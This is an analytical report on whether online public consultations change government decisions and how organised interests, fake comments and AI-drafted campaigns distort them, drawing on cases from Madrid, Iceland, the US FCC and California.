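Someone who distrusts consultation could read all these results as instructions for keeping people quiet. This objection has force in China, where citizens cannot vote the government out. Truex (2017), in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, showed a randomly chosen group of Chinese internet users the online participation portals of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. Those users were more satisfied with the regime and felt that the government was more responsive, though the effects had limits. An essay in La Vie des idées (2026) describes consultation as a strategy authoritarian governments use to gather information and defuse possible unrest without giving up control. Owen's *Participatory Authoritarianism* describes a similar combination in local government in Russia and China, where citizens deal directly with officials on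 policy but the state limits and directs what they may do.

The same essay cites research in which Chinese consultation measurably affected policy, within a narrow margin. But Bogs, in *Participation Disenchants*, found evidence that taking part online for the first time significantly lowers people's sense that they can influence politics that way. Truex and Bogs measured different attitudes, but together their findings suggest that a portal may improve a government's image more among people who have heard of it than among people who have used it.

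Critics make a similar argument about democracies. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* holds that legitimacy requires citizens to demand justification from those who govern them, and that assemblies can sideline this demand because they can easily serve the authorities. Beyers and Arras acknowledge the danger in their own results. If people react to descriptions of a process, officials and journalists could manipulate them by choosing what to describe.

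The usual reply is that a fair procedure is valuable in itself. People who must obey a rule deserve a hearing and an explanation even if the decision goes against them, just as someone who loses in court is better off for having had a judge who listened. On this view, people who accept a decision more readily after being consulted are responding reasonably to better treatment, and calling this manipulation underestimates them.

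The comparison with a court also limits the reply, because a hearing has this value only if the judge could have ruled the other way. If the judge had written the verdict beforehand, the loser might leave just as satisfied, but only because she believed something false. The same test applies to a consultation. Would people still accept the decision if they knew exactly what had happened to their input? Flemish respondents did know, and their acceptance fell when the government had rejected the advice, so an informed public is not easy to placate. The danger is that an organiser could publicise the launch of a consultation and then say little about the outcome, gaining acceptance without the drop that follows when people learn their advice was rejected.

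The Indonesian villages are a harder case because nobody there hid anything. Women were happier with their project after a direct vote, although the type of project they chose seems to have moved closer to what village leaders wanted. Olken suspects that leaders had more influence over which projects the poorer hamlets nominated. But the vote also brought the women's projects to poorer hamlets, where the women could use them. The vote may have given women real power over where a project went but very little over which projects were on the ballot.

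The public sometimes wants assemblies to have a purely advisory role. Bächtiger reports in *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* that, in experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, most people were very reluctant to give assemblies power or autonomy and preferred them as additions to existing institutions. Support for stronger assemblies came mainly from people who had taken part in one, or who trusted their fellow citizens and distrusted politicians. An advisory assembly does not cheat people who want politicians to decide, but those people have not agreed to let politicians ignore its advice.

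## Does online input change what is decided?

Governments leave much of the public's advice unused. Residents of Madrid submitted more than 28,000 proposals to the city's online platform between 2015 and early 2022. Only one became policy, according to Noveck, Gambrell and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding and Strengthening Engagement on Decide Madrid*, an evaluation that the city council commissioned. Yet Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, found that local councils in three Spanish regions had fully carried out 36 per cent of the proposals in their sample. The results differ partly because the two teams counted different things.

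### Three ways to measure uptake

The most direct method is to take a list of proposals and find out what happened to each. The result depends heavily on which proposals are on the list. Font and colleagues started from proposals that came out of a participatory process, sometimes after participants had voted on or ranked them, but the Madrid figure includes every proposal anyone submitted through a form.

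The answer also depends on what counts as success. Font and colleagues counted a proposal as a failure if officials formally accepted it and then did nothing. On Decidim, the platform created by Barcelona's city council, officials can mark a proposal as accepted or rejected. An acceptance rate based on those labels counts promises, so it will normally be higher than the share of proposals a council carries out.

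A second method is to compare drafts of a law or plan from before and after the public commented. A third is to ask officials. In a British study from 2001 that Font and colleagues cite, a third of local authorities felt that public participation had a significant effect on final decisions. That is low, given that the authorities were judging their own work.

Researchers using any of the three methods can mistake agreement for influence. Suppose residents make 100 proposals and the council had already planned to do 30 of them. It carries out those 30, plus six of the other 70. A researcher who traces the proposals will report an uptake of 36 per cent, although only six of the proposals changed the council's plans. Comparing drafts reduces the problem, but officials may have changed their minds between drafts for some other reason.

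### What Spanish councils picked

Font and colleagues studied which proposals councils choose. They randomly selected up to 20 proposals from each of 39 processes that councils in Andalusia, Catalonia and the Madrid region ran between 2007 and 2011, before Decidim or Madrid's platform existed. The processes included participatory budgets, strategic plans and advisory councils, and were not specifically online. In 2014 the researchers used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to establish what had happened to more than 550 proposals.

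About a third of the sampled proposals had failed completely, and councils had carried out another third only in part or in a different form. One council built what residents had asked for, but in a quite different area, and another offered an activity at weekends instead of on weekdays as residents had wanted. Nearly every council was selective. Councils carried out all the sampled proposals in full in only four of the 39 processes, and carried out none in only three.

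The table gives the chance of full implementation that the researchers' statistical model predicts, with and without each feature.

| Feature | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both governing politicians and the responsible civil servants | 17% | 46% |
| Money available from outside the council | 31% | 49% |
| High cost (compared with low cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Challenges existing policy | 42% | 26% |
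| Comes from participatory budgeting | 30% | 51% |
| Facilitators, outside consultants and good information (all three, compared with none) | 24% | 45% |

Support inside the town hall made the largest difference, as one would expect if officials mostly adopted what they already wanted. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers collected their data at least three years after the event, and officials may well remember supporting a project that now exists even if they didn't at the time.

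Councils carried out 26 per cent of challenging proposals in full, which a complete cynic would have to explain. In some cases, residents may have changed a council's mind. In others, a new mayor may have wanted to abandon an old policy and used public demand as a justification. These cases can't be told apart from the data.

A town's size, wealth and previous experience of participation made no detectable difference. But with only 25 towns in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

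### When a ministry asks the question

A government that does not yet know what to do should be easier to influence. Taiwan's ministries seem to have been in that position when Uber arrived in 2013. They had to settle whether to allow the service, how to regulate it and how to keep competition with taxis fair. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) reports that in 2015 the ministries responsible for transport, economic affairs and finance asked the vTaiwan programme to take on these questions. This led to the Polis conversation in which supporters and opponents of Uber both backed compulsory liability insurance.

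Taiwan later brought app-based taxis under new rules, so the Uber case is a plausible example of influence, but a transport ministry might well require insurance without consulting anyone. The ministries probably learned from the consultation that Uber's own supporters would not object.

vTaiwan has since used Polis on dozens of issues, with more than 200,000 participants. Its admirers often quote the share of its cases that led to government action. However high that share is, it says little about uptake. A ministry that brings a question to the public usually means to do something about it anyway, and "action" need not be the action that participants wanted.

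Finland's environment ministry also consulted the public early, but gained much less from it. *Crowdsourced Deliberation* (Aitamurto and Landemore, 2016) describes the ministry's attempt to reform the 1995 law on off-road traffic, which mainly covers snowmobiles and quad bikes. A bill from the previous government had caused controversy and expired in parliament. In spring 2013 the ministry and a parliamentary committee therefore invited the public to contribute online before a new bill was written. About 700 people supplied some 500 ideas, 4,000 comments and 24,000 votes. Researchers and civil servants sorted the ideas, the crowd and a group of experts evaluated them, and the ministry had a report by October.

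Aitamurto and Landemore, who ran the exercise themselves, wrote about it before the reform was complete. They studied the quality of the discussion and found it deliberative, which is good evidence that strangers can argue constructively about snowmobile rules. They did not study the discussion's effect on the law, so their article contains no evidence that participants changed those rules.

### Twenty-nine changes to a constitution

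Iceland's attempt to write a new constitution allows a much closer look at the effect of online input, because the drafters posted successive drafts online and invited suggestions. A council of 25 people wrote the drafts between April and July 2011, after the banking collapse of 2008 and the protests that followed. Government ministers and members of parliament could not serve on the council.

Hudson (2017), in *Does Public Participation Really Matter?*, used software to find every change between successive drafts, then searched the public's proposals for a matching demand. He counted a proposal as successful if it made a specific request or complaint and the text later changed to meet it. Of 311 substantive proposals, 29 (9.3 per cent) were successful.

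The right to internet access shows how the method works. On 21 June a member of the public wrote that free access to information was important, citing a recent United Nations report that described internet access as a human right. Three days later the council added such a right to its draft. Another person then asked for the access to be uncensored, and in its draft of 12 July the council promised "unrestricted access".

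The second change is hard to explain without the second comment. The first change's link to the first comment is less certain, because the UN report had come out a month earlier and council members could have read it. Hudson accepts that his test cannot rule out other causes. He showed his list to several council members, who could not recall every item but thought it a reasonable account and challenged none of it, though they had an interest in agreeing. One of the successful members of the public declined to claim full credit. The count may also be too low, because it leaves out any influence on which subjects the council discussed.

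Proposals about rights were about 16 percentage points more likely to succeed than proposals about political institutions. Drafters can add a right to a list without changing the rest of the text, whereas a new electoral system creates losers and requires changes elsewhere. Organised groups did no better than individuals, contrary to Hudson's expectation, but few groups took part. The participants were not representative of Iceland's population. The 311 proposals came from 204 people, about three-quarters of them men, and nine men wrote almost a quarter of the proposals.

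Iceland also had complete expert drafts from before the public commented, which most consultations lack. *When public participation matters* compares these drafts with the council's text and concludes that participation made a causal difference. The comparison is valuable, but it tests the whole process. The council's members were not professional politicians, and they might have written something different from the experts even if they had received no suggestions.

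None of the 29 changes became law. In October 2012 two-thirds of voters approved the draft in a non-binding referendum, on a turnout of about 50 per cent. Parliament did not hold a separate vote on it before the April 2013 election, which returned the centre-right parties to power, and had still not ratified it when Hudson wrote. He suspects that the absence of parties from the drafting left the drafters free to listen to the public, but also left the parties with little stake in the text.

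### Two proposals out of 28,000

Madrid promised its residents more than Iceland did. Activists from the protests of 2011 entered the city government in 2015 and launched Decide Madrid that September. Any resident aged 16 or over could start a proposal, and if 1 per cent of that population supported it within twelve months, the whole city would vote on it. Iglesias Alonso and Barbeito Iglesias (2020), in *Participatory Democracy in Local Government*, report that the government promised to defend winning proposals before the full council as its own. This promise was political because Spanish law does not allow binding local referendums of this kind. The city also promised to study each winning proposal and publish either a plan for carrying it out or its reasons for not doing so.

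Two proposals from the platform's first year reached the threshold: a 14-point sustainability plan and a single ticket for all public transport. In February 2017 about 214,000 people voted, or 8 per cent of those eligible, and nine out of ten supported each proposal.

The sustainability plan led to a new commission to monitor the city's climate policy, a small result for a plan with 14 points. Sources disagree about what happened to the single public transport ticket. The GovLab's *Beyond Protest* reports that the council approved both proposals in May 2017 and posted plans for implementing them. Noveck and colleagues, writing later for the same organisation, say that the city government rejected the ticket that year. The council may have approved the idea and then dropped it. It does not run all the public transport in Madrid, so it could not have introduced such a ticket alone.

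The 1 per cent threshold explains most of the failures. Even after the city halved it from 2 per cent in 2016, a proposal needed about 27,000 supporters. The platform had 400,000 registered users in 2018, so one in fifteen would have had to support the same proposal within a year. Few proposals got even halfway. Noveck and colleagues add that the site attracted many duplicate proposals, which presumably split support. City staff did not tell people whether an idea was legal or practical, or whether the council was already working on it.

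There is a case for a high threshold. The designers wanted "speed bumps" to stop a small, excited group from pushing a measure through. But when only two proposals get through in more than six years, residents have very little reason to write another. Participation in this part of the site fell, while consultations started by the city drew more people.

In the February 2017 vote, too, 32 of the 34 questions came from the city council. One asked residents to choose a design for the Plaza de España, and OIDP's *More than 212,000 people participate in the first citizen vote in Madrid* (2017) reports that a project called "Welcome Mother Nature" won. Voters had a real choice between designs, but those designs had already reached a final round.

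### Which conditions go with uptake?

Of all the conditions, having a budget has the strongest evidence, because that evidence comes from a comparison of many processes. In the Spanish towns, the chance of full implementation was 51 per cent with participatory budgeting and 30 per cent without it. This is probably because the council has already set the money aside, so officials have fewer later chances to block or alter a project. However, the councils that chose participatory budgeting may already have been keener to deliver.

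Decide Madrid offers a second comparison, within one city and on one website. Residents submitted about 3,300 projects for the 2018 participatory budget. Iglesias Alonso and Barbeito Iglesias give two figures for how many reached the final vote, roughly 300 and roughly 700. Even the lower figure is 9 per cent of projects, compared with 0.01 per cent of ordinary proposals by that time. Budget projects differed from ordinary proposals in having money attached, and they also did not need 27,000 supporters to reach the ballot. Residents had a good deal of influence through the budget, but it covered only about 2 per cent of the city's spending.

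Looser comparisons also suggest that public input changes a decision only if the question is still open. *The impact of public participation in constitution making* compares Iceland with Brazil and South Africa, which also invited the public to submit proposals. Public input had a negligible effect in South Africa, where strong parties controlled the drafting, and scattered effects in Brazil, where parties were weak. The explanation is that drafters who have already made commitments to a party have little room to respond. One Icelandic drafter told Hudson that "there was really no cost in considering sensible suggestions".

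But the three countries also differed in how many proposals they received, which could matter as much. Brazil's drafters received 72,719 and South Africa's more than 15,000, while Iceland's 25 council members had 311 to read, about a dozen each. If a government copied Iceland's openness but received as many proposals as Brazil, its drafters might not have time to read them closely enough to be persuaded.

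Egypt's 2012 constitution allows a before-and-after comparison within one country. Maboudi and Nadi analysed more than 650,000 online votes and comments on the draft articles. Articles that the public liked less were more likely to change. Some of that surely reflects agreement rather than influence, since the drafters may have disliked the same articles. However, changes in line with public feedback fell sharply after the non-Islamist members boycotted the drafting assembly. This fits the idea that online comments have the most influence when a member of the drafting body can use them in an ongoing debate. The fall may also reflect timing, because the boycott came later in the process, when any drafting body is less inclined to reopen its text.

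Consulting the public before writing a draft is common advice, but little evidence supports it. In Iceland, later proposals were less likely to succeed than earlier ones, but the effect was small. Finland consulted before drafting, and three years later no new law had resulted. All 28,000 of Madrid's proposals also came before any draft. Early input probably helps when officials are about to make a decision, but it does not ensure that they make one.

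The case for a duty to answer rests on single examples, and they are not encouraging. Madrid had such a duty for proposals that won a vote, and it produced one commission. Under the European Citizens' Initiative, the European Commission must give a reasoned reply to any petition with a million valid signatures from enough EU countries, but it may decline to propose a law. Font and colleagues tested a related idea, that councils would deliver more if a higher authority took part and could hold them to account, and found no detectable effect. A duty to answer may still be useful, since people who receive reasons can at least dispute them, and no one has compared similar bodies with and without the duty.

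Several of these cases suggest that the body consulting the public must have the power to carry out the result, a condition that promoters of consultation mention less often. Iceland's council could write a constitution but not enact it. The European Commission accepted the public's answer on changing the clocks, but national governments did not agree. The Conference on the Future of Europe, which the EU held in 2021 and 2022, combined an online platform with citizens' panels, and some of its proposals would require new treaties that every member state must ratify. These cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often the problem arises.

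The evidence on whether online participation continues after an election also comes from single cases, and Madrid, the usual example, is less clear than it seems. A centre-right coalition took over in 2019. Democracy Technologies reports that the platform's budget was then halved, and Iglesias Alonso and Barbeito Iglesias describe the site as unused from that May. But Noveck and colleagues' data, which run to 2021, show growing participation in the consultations that the city started. Participation declined in the part of the site where residents set the agenda, but the election cannot explain that decline because it began earlier. No proposal came near the threshold again after the vote of February 2017, although the platform's founders remained in office for another two years.

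## When do organised interests take over a consultation?

Organised groups had no more success than individuals in changing Iceland's draft constitution, but few of them took part. Many more take part when an agency proposes rules for banks, power plants or broadband. They can steer such a consultation by outnumbering everyone else, supplying technical detail that officials need, shaping the question before the public sees it, or faking support.

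Only faking is always dishonest. A firm that warns officials about an unworkable deadline may be right, and the public then gains if they listen. Evidence that business often gets what it asks for is therefore not enough to show capture, because the change may also have improved the rule for everyone else.

### Outnumbering the public

In a mass comment campaign, one organiser prompts many people to send similar submissions. Suppose that 2,700 people answer a state government's online consultation and 40 per cent of them, or 1,080, back a measure. If a campaign then persuades another 540 supporters to reply, the result is a tie. If it persuades 1,000, backing rises to 2,080 out of 3,700, or 56 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind or lied.

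Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* finds that public interest groups, rather than industry campaigns, mobilise most mass comments in the United States, and that a few large organisations dominate. Most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which reflects the organisers' party leanings. The people who sign may be sincere, but many would never have heard of the draft rule without an email from the group. An official who treats the number of comments as a measure of public opinion is therefore partly measuring the size of the groups' mailing lists.

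Organised groups also speak for people who would not comment themselves. Renters rarely spoke at the Massachusetts zoning meetings that Einstein and colleagues studied, but a tenants' union could have spoken for them. Excluding organised interests would leave such meetings to the homeowners who already attend.

A large number of replies gives a campaign power only if officials treat replies as votes. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require this. Yackee (2019) writes in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* that the law gives the public a right to participate but no right to influence the result.

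Research is mixed on whether having more supporters gives a group more influence over agencies. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, found that organisations with more members were no more successful at changing financial rules. Judge-Lord, in *Conclusion*, reports that campaigns can change what agencies address, and that an agency is more likely to respond to a concern when more people raise it.

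These findings are compatible because Carpenter and colleagues excluded comments from individuals and looked for wording that agencies had copied from organisations' submissions. Ten thousand one-line letters might persuade an agency to reconsider a rule without contributing any wording to it.

### Supplying the detail officials need

Technical comments have a more consistent record of success. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules, mainly about transport and labour, from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Business sent 57 per cent of the comments, government bodies 19 per cent, and everyone else 22 per cent, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that appears to be describing the same study, although it counts 40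 rules.

*Determinants of Upper-Class Dominance in the Heavenly Chorus* (Rasmussen and Carroll, 2013) examines business dominance in the EU's online consultations. The title alludes to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's complaint in 1960 that the chorus of pressure groups sang with an upper-class accent. Officials could still ignore the groups that dominate a consultation, so researchers have to measure influence separately from participation.

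Carpenter and colleagues collected 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened US financial regulation after the banking crisis. They matched 52,672 of these comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up, and compared those organisations with similar ones that had not commented.

About 12 per cent of commercial banks had commented on at least one rule, compared with 3 per cent of non-profit savings associations, 2 per cent of credit unions and 0.2 per cent of other non-profits. Size explains only some of this difference. The researchers' model puts the chance of commenting at 29 per cent for a commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets and 12 per cent for a savings association of the same size. Non-profits that commented were also wealthier, with average assets of $98 million, about eleven times the average for those that did not.

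The researchers measured a comment's success by looking for phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. The highest-scoring comment came from a law firm acting for the US Chamber of Commerce and several companies. It included a 19-page letter and a marked-up copy of a draft rule on whistleblowers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted several of the edits.

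Wealthier companies' comments shared more text with the final rules, apparently because they showed more expertise. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words, and every ten technical terms with about one more. Campaign donations and total lobbying expenditure did not explain a significant share of wealthy companies' success. If that is right, limits on donations would do little to make this stage of rulemaking more equal.

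The measure has some weaknesses. A comment and a rule may both copy a third document, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. They also count words in the preamble, where an agency may repeat an argument to reject it. An 84-page comment contains more technical terms than a two-page one and more phrases that could match, so length may explain part of the pattern. The link with wealth was less clear among non-profits, and Rashin's earlier study of SEC rules found no link between an organisation's resources and its success.

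Groups can also get expertise without paying for it. One of the five highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer rights group, which had noticed that a rule restricted banks' investments but not those of their top employees. The SEC extended the rule as the group suggested. Although an organised group supplied the wording, this is hard to describe as capture.

Detailed comments can also help prepare a lawsuit. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while well-funded groups sent enormous comments that seemed designed to fill the record with material for later litigation. An official who leaves a technical objection unanswered may have to defend that omission in court.

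### Before the draft and after the deadline

An agency may have made most of its choices before the public can comment. US draft rules were once short and vague, but Yackee says they are now often fully formed policy documents. Firms that an agency regulates tend to be in touch with its staff long before a draft appears, while public interest groups are much less likely to be.

A dispute over debit card fees shows how uneven this contact can be. The Dodd-Frank Act limited the fees of large banks and exempted those with less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks feared that the limit would become the norm for all banks, and their trade association asked the Federal Reserve to require separate fee scales, but it did not. Carpenter and colleagues report that Federal Reserve officials held several individual meetings with large banks, including Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, while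 developing the rule, but none with a small bank. They suggest the large banks' dominance of the lobbying as one possible explanation for the outcome.

Libgober (2023) tried to estimate the value of access to regulators from companies' share prices. Companies that met regulators or commented on financial rules gained tens of billions of dollars more in market value than expected. In comparisons with their most similar competitors, only the meetings were associated with extra gains. This suggests that public comments are a less valuable form of lobbying than meetings, although investors may have been reacting to something else about those companies.

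Lobbying continues after the comment period closes, so even a perfectly representative set of comments can't protect a rule from later edits. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews significant rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 of these reviews and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but found no such pattern for public interest groups. Yackee cites a later estimate that the content of rules lobbied at this stage changed by an average of 18 per cent.

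Some evidence also counts against the idea that business controls the agenda. Anyone may petition a US agency to start work on a rule. In *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, Walters (2019) found that business filed more of these petitions than other groups, but saw little sign that it had fully captured the agencies that received them. However, petitions are public, and a company with easy access to officials has less need to file one.

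Online platforms are open to the same kind of influence. Madrid's council wrote 32 of the 34 questions in its 2017 vote, so a developer who persuaded the council to leave a question out would not have needed to persuade any voters.

### Faking support

The largest known case of fake comments concerned net neutrality. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

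Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments in the 2017 consultation on net neutrality, or about 50 cents per comment (The Republic, *NY AG*). A 19-year-old college student was apparently responsible for another 7.7 million (Government Technology, *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*).

The broadband companies had hired marketing firms to find supporters, and some of those firms made them up. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but the Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. A company that pays for a large number of supporters can therefore get fake ones without asking for them.

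The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. The FCC had proposed the repeal before any of them arrived, and there were millions of fakes on both sides, since the student's comments favoured keeping the rules. But the fakes damaged the record, because anyone who wanted to know what the public thought had to find about 4 million other comments among 18 million fakes.

Until September 2026, users could inflate the count on regulations.gov, the US government's comment website, without writing extra comments. A user who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on a land management proposal, the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026).

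Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, but the agency had posted 164,654. Marcum and Haddad also found that a maintenance order for a single aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They cannot prove that anyone inflated that figure, but they know of no other explanation. The website's operator removed the question from the form on 4 September but did not correct the old totals.

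A more traditional fraud came to light in August 2026. The Department of Labor had proposed making it easier to include private equity and cryptocurrency in 401(k) plans, the main type of workplace pension in the United States. Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 supportive comments and found that they used five templates and gave no signatures or personal information. Some carried the names of dead people. According to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of the people named and found five cases in which they or their relatives denied sending anything. Bloomberg also asked more than two dozen supporters of the rule, including investment firms and trade groups, and none said they knew who was responsible.

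More than 30,000 comments opposed the 401(k) proposal, so the suspicious comments supporting it did not create the appearance of a majority. *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026) reports that the department went ahead anyway, and that the final rule reached the White House for review on 5 November.

### When software writes the letters

Fake comments may matter more to a board that is closely divided and rarely hears from the public. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted on new fees for gas furnaces and water heaters. Its agenda items normally attract a handful of comments, but a consultant organised more than 20,000 emails opposing this one through CiviClick, a company that advertises its advocacy platform as AI-powered. The board rejected the fees by seven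 votes to five.

Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff were suspicious and contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not written the emails. People whose names had been misused may have been the most likely to answer, so these replies may overstate how common misuse was. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had approached more than half a million people. At that scale, a response from about one person in 25 would have produced 20,000 genuine emails.

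It is also unclear what the AI did. CiviClick's website advertises help with writing customised letters, but the agency never concluded that AI had written these. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. However, the newspaper's investigation, published in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, describes other pressures. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments were opposed, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the outcome.

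Similar complaints have followed elsewhere. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026) mentions allegations about CiviClick emails in a dispute over gas infrastructure in North Carolina. San Francisco Bay Area residents have denied sending comments filed in their names on pollution rules. Planning Magazine also describes a British service that uses AI to submit a person's objection to every housing project under review. That person is real, but may not have looked at any of the projects.

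AI may affect consultations more by making campaigns harder to recognise than by making false comments cheaper, since the Federal Communications Commission case shows that such comments were already cheap. The 401(k) comments looked suspicious because their wording hardly varied, and the European Commission relied on a similar sign when it checked its clock-change consultation for copied answers. A language model can word every letter differently, so officials may mistake one campaign for thousands of people who reached the same view independently.

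The same technology could help people who cannot afford a law firm. If wealthy companies' comments succeed because of technical skill, a good drafting tool might help a tenant or small charity close some of the gap. But companies have these tools too, along with private data and access to officials, so the gap could remain much the same.

### What a lottery keeps out

Choosing participants by lot greatly reduces the value of recruiting supporters, if the lottery covers everyone. Suppose the state in the earlier hypothetical has 39 million residents and the campaign again has 1,000 supporters.

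| How the state hears from people | What the 1,000 supporters can expect |
|---|---|
| Counts the replies to an open consultation | Backing for the measure rises from 40% to 56% |
| Draws 150 assembly members from the 3,700 people who replied | About 41 seats |
| Draws 150 assembly members from all 39 million residents | About 0.004 seats |

The last figure is 150 × 1,000 / 39,000,000. It assumes that everyone invited accepts, which never happens. If one resident in twenty accepts, the state must invite about 3,000 people to fill 150 seats. Even if every invited campaign supporter accepts, the campaign can expect only 0.08 seats.

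Strong feelings that many residents share are harder to keep out. If 10 per cent of residents care intensely about the issue and are three times as likely as others to accept an invitation, they will fill about 25 per cent of the seats. Balancing the members by age, sex, education and region may not correct this, because people who care intensely may resemble everyone else in those respects.

A lottery also doesn't protect the agenda, the briefing or the choice of experts. An assembly on gas heaters might be asked how quickly to replace them, or whether to replace them at all. Its briefing could open with the fees and the cost of rewiring older homes, or with the nearly 2,500 premature deaths that the South Coast agency expected its rules to prevent. Both briefings could be accurate and still lead members to different conclusions. A campaign that could expect 0.004 seats from the lottery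 might still supply one of the ten experts the members hear.

When participants are chosen by lottery, an organised interest therefore does better to lobby whoever writes the programme than to recruit members of the public. When a company consults people about its own product, it may write the programme itself. The body running an assembly can make this influence harder by publishing the briefing in advance, asking opposing sides to check it, and letting members call their own witnesses. But someone still has to decide which sides count as opposing, and may overlook some groups.

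### Which safeguards would help?

Identity checks can block fake comments, but they don't stop a campaign that recruits real people. The South Coast agency is considering a system to verify that a human sent each submission. Such a check would probably have stopped the student who submitted 7.7 million comments.

Identity checks can also exclude the public. If the South Coast agency had counted only the senders who confirmed their emails, two of the roughly 175 it contacted would have remained, although many of the others may have been real people who ignored an unexpected message. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by Planning Magazine, worries that people will stay away if they fear a data leak. She suggests asking only for something like a postcode, but a campaign with a database of names and addresses can supply that too.

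California has tried to define in law who counts as a member of the public. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) records that a bill by State Senator Christopher Cabaldon became law on 30 September. The March version, analysed in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in certain transparency laws. Such a definition lets an agency disregard a comment from a machine. It helps less when a resident has approved an email drafted by software, or when an email uses a resident's name without permission, because the agency must first find out which kind it has received.

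Funding disclosure would address more of the problem and burden ordinary commenters less. The consultant behind the South Coast emails did not respond when the *Los Angeles Times* asked who had paid for them. If organisers had to name their funders and list the submissions they prompted, officials could treat 20,000 emails as one campaign and still consider what they said. Dishonest organisers would presumably not disclose their role, and Bloomberg found that those who fake comments seldom face punishment. But the rule would at least apply to companies that want to obey the law and currently have no duty to ask how their contractors find supporters.

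Weighting replies by age or region does little against a campaign, which can recruit supporters of every age in every region. Some agencies instead group identical letters. Marcum and Haddad describe a water rule for which the US Environmental Protection Agency received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095, with 47 records representing mass campaigns. Grouping works well for finding out which arguments people made, as long as the letters are recognisably alike. Officials would still need a random sample to learn how many people agree.

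Separate channels would let officials use firms' knowledge without mistaking it for public opinion. Firms and campaign groups would submit technical evidence under their own names, individuals would describe how a decision affects them, and officials would report the two sets of responses separately. The public might well approve. In Beyers and Arras's survey, Belgians rated a balanced committee of business and citizen groups above an open online consultation. However, legal status is a poor basis for assigning respondents to channels, because industry associations are often non-profits. Carpenter and colleagues had to classify them with the companies they represent.

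Separating the channels also does not reduce the difference in expertise. Carpenter and colleagues suggest legal help and subsidies for poorer organisations. This resembles what Arnstein saw work in the 1960s, when residents' groups had money to hire their own experts. Alliances may be another way to share expertise. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Carpenter and colleagues note that better-resourced coalitions are among those with influence, so small groups might need the subsidy even if they work together.

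## What happened when governments consulted online about AI?

In 2026, California consulted its residents about AI by combining an open questionnaire with demographic questions, a lottery and small-group discussions. It used Engaged California, a state programme modelled on digital democracy projects in Taiwan. The state's Office of Data and Innovation had already used the programme to consult people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires and then state employees. Governor Gavin Newsom opened it to every resident for the first time on 7 May.

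According to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, the questionnaire covered how AI had affected people's jobs and workplaces, how they expected it to affect the economy, and what the government should do about these effects. The last question allowed almost any answer, but none of the three was about when or how a company should release a powerful model.

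Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) gives 2 July as the closing date for the first phase. Small groups then met online with facilitators. The Office of Data and Innovation said in *California wants to hear from you* that it would choose group members by lottery from first-phase participants who had expressed interest, and that the first-phase answers would shape the groups' topics.

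### Who answered in California

Engaged California reports that over 2,700 people, or about one Californian in 14,000, took part in the surveys and live discussions. As in the EU's consultation on clock changes, the participants were volunteers who had heard about the questionnaire and wanted to fill it in, which matters more than their number.

The organisers tried to broaden the group. Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026) mentions questions about age, gender, race and ethnicity. A dashboard showed officials which regions and industries were missing so they could look for more people there. Jeffery Marino, director of the Office of Data and Innovation, told Government Technology that the value of the results depended on how well the state publicised the exercise.

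Such checks do little to correct for the overrepresentation of people with strong feelings, and a lottery among volunteers can make that bias worse. Suppose 10 per cent of Californians are very worried about AI and are four times as likely as everyone else to fill in the questionnaire. They will make up about 31 per cent of respondents. If they are also twice as likely as other respondents to volunteer for a discussion, they will make up about 47 per cent of the pool, and a fair lottery will give them about the same share of the seats.

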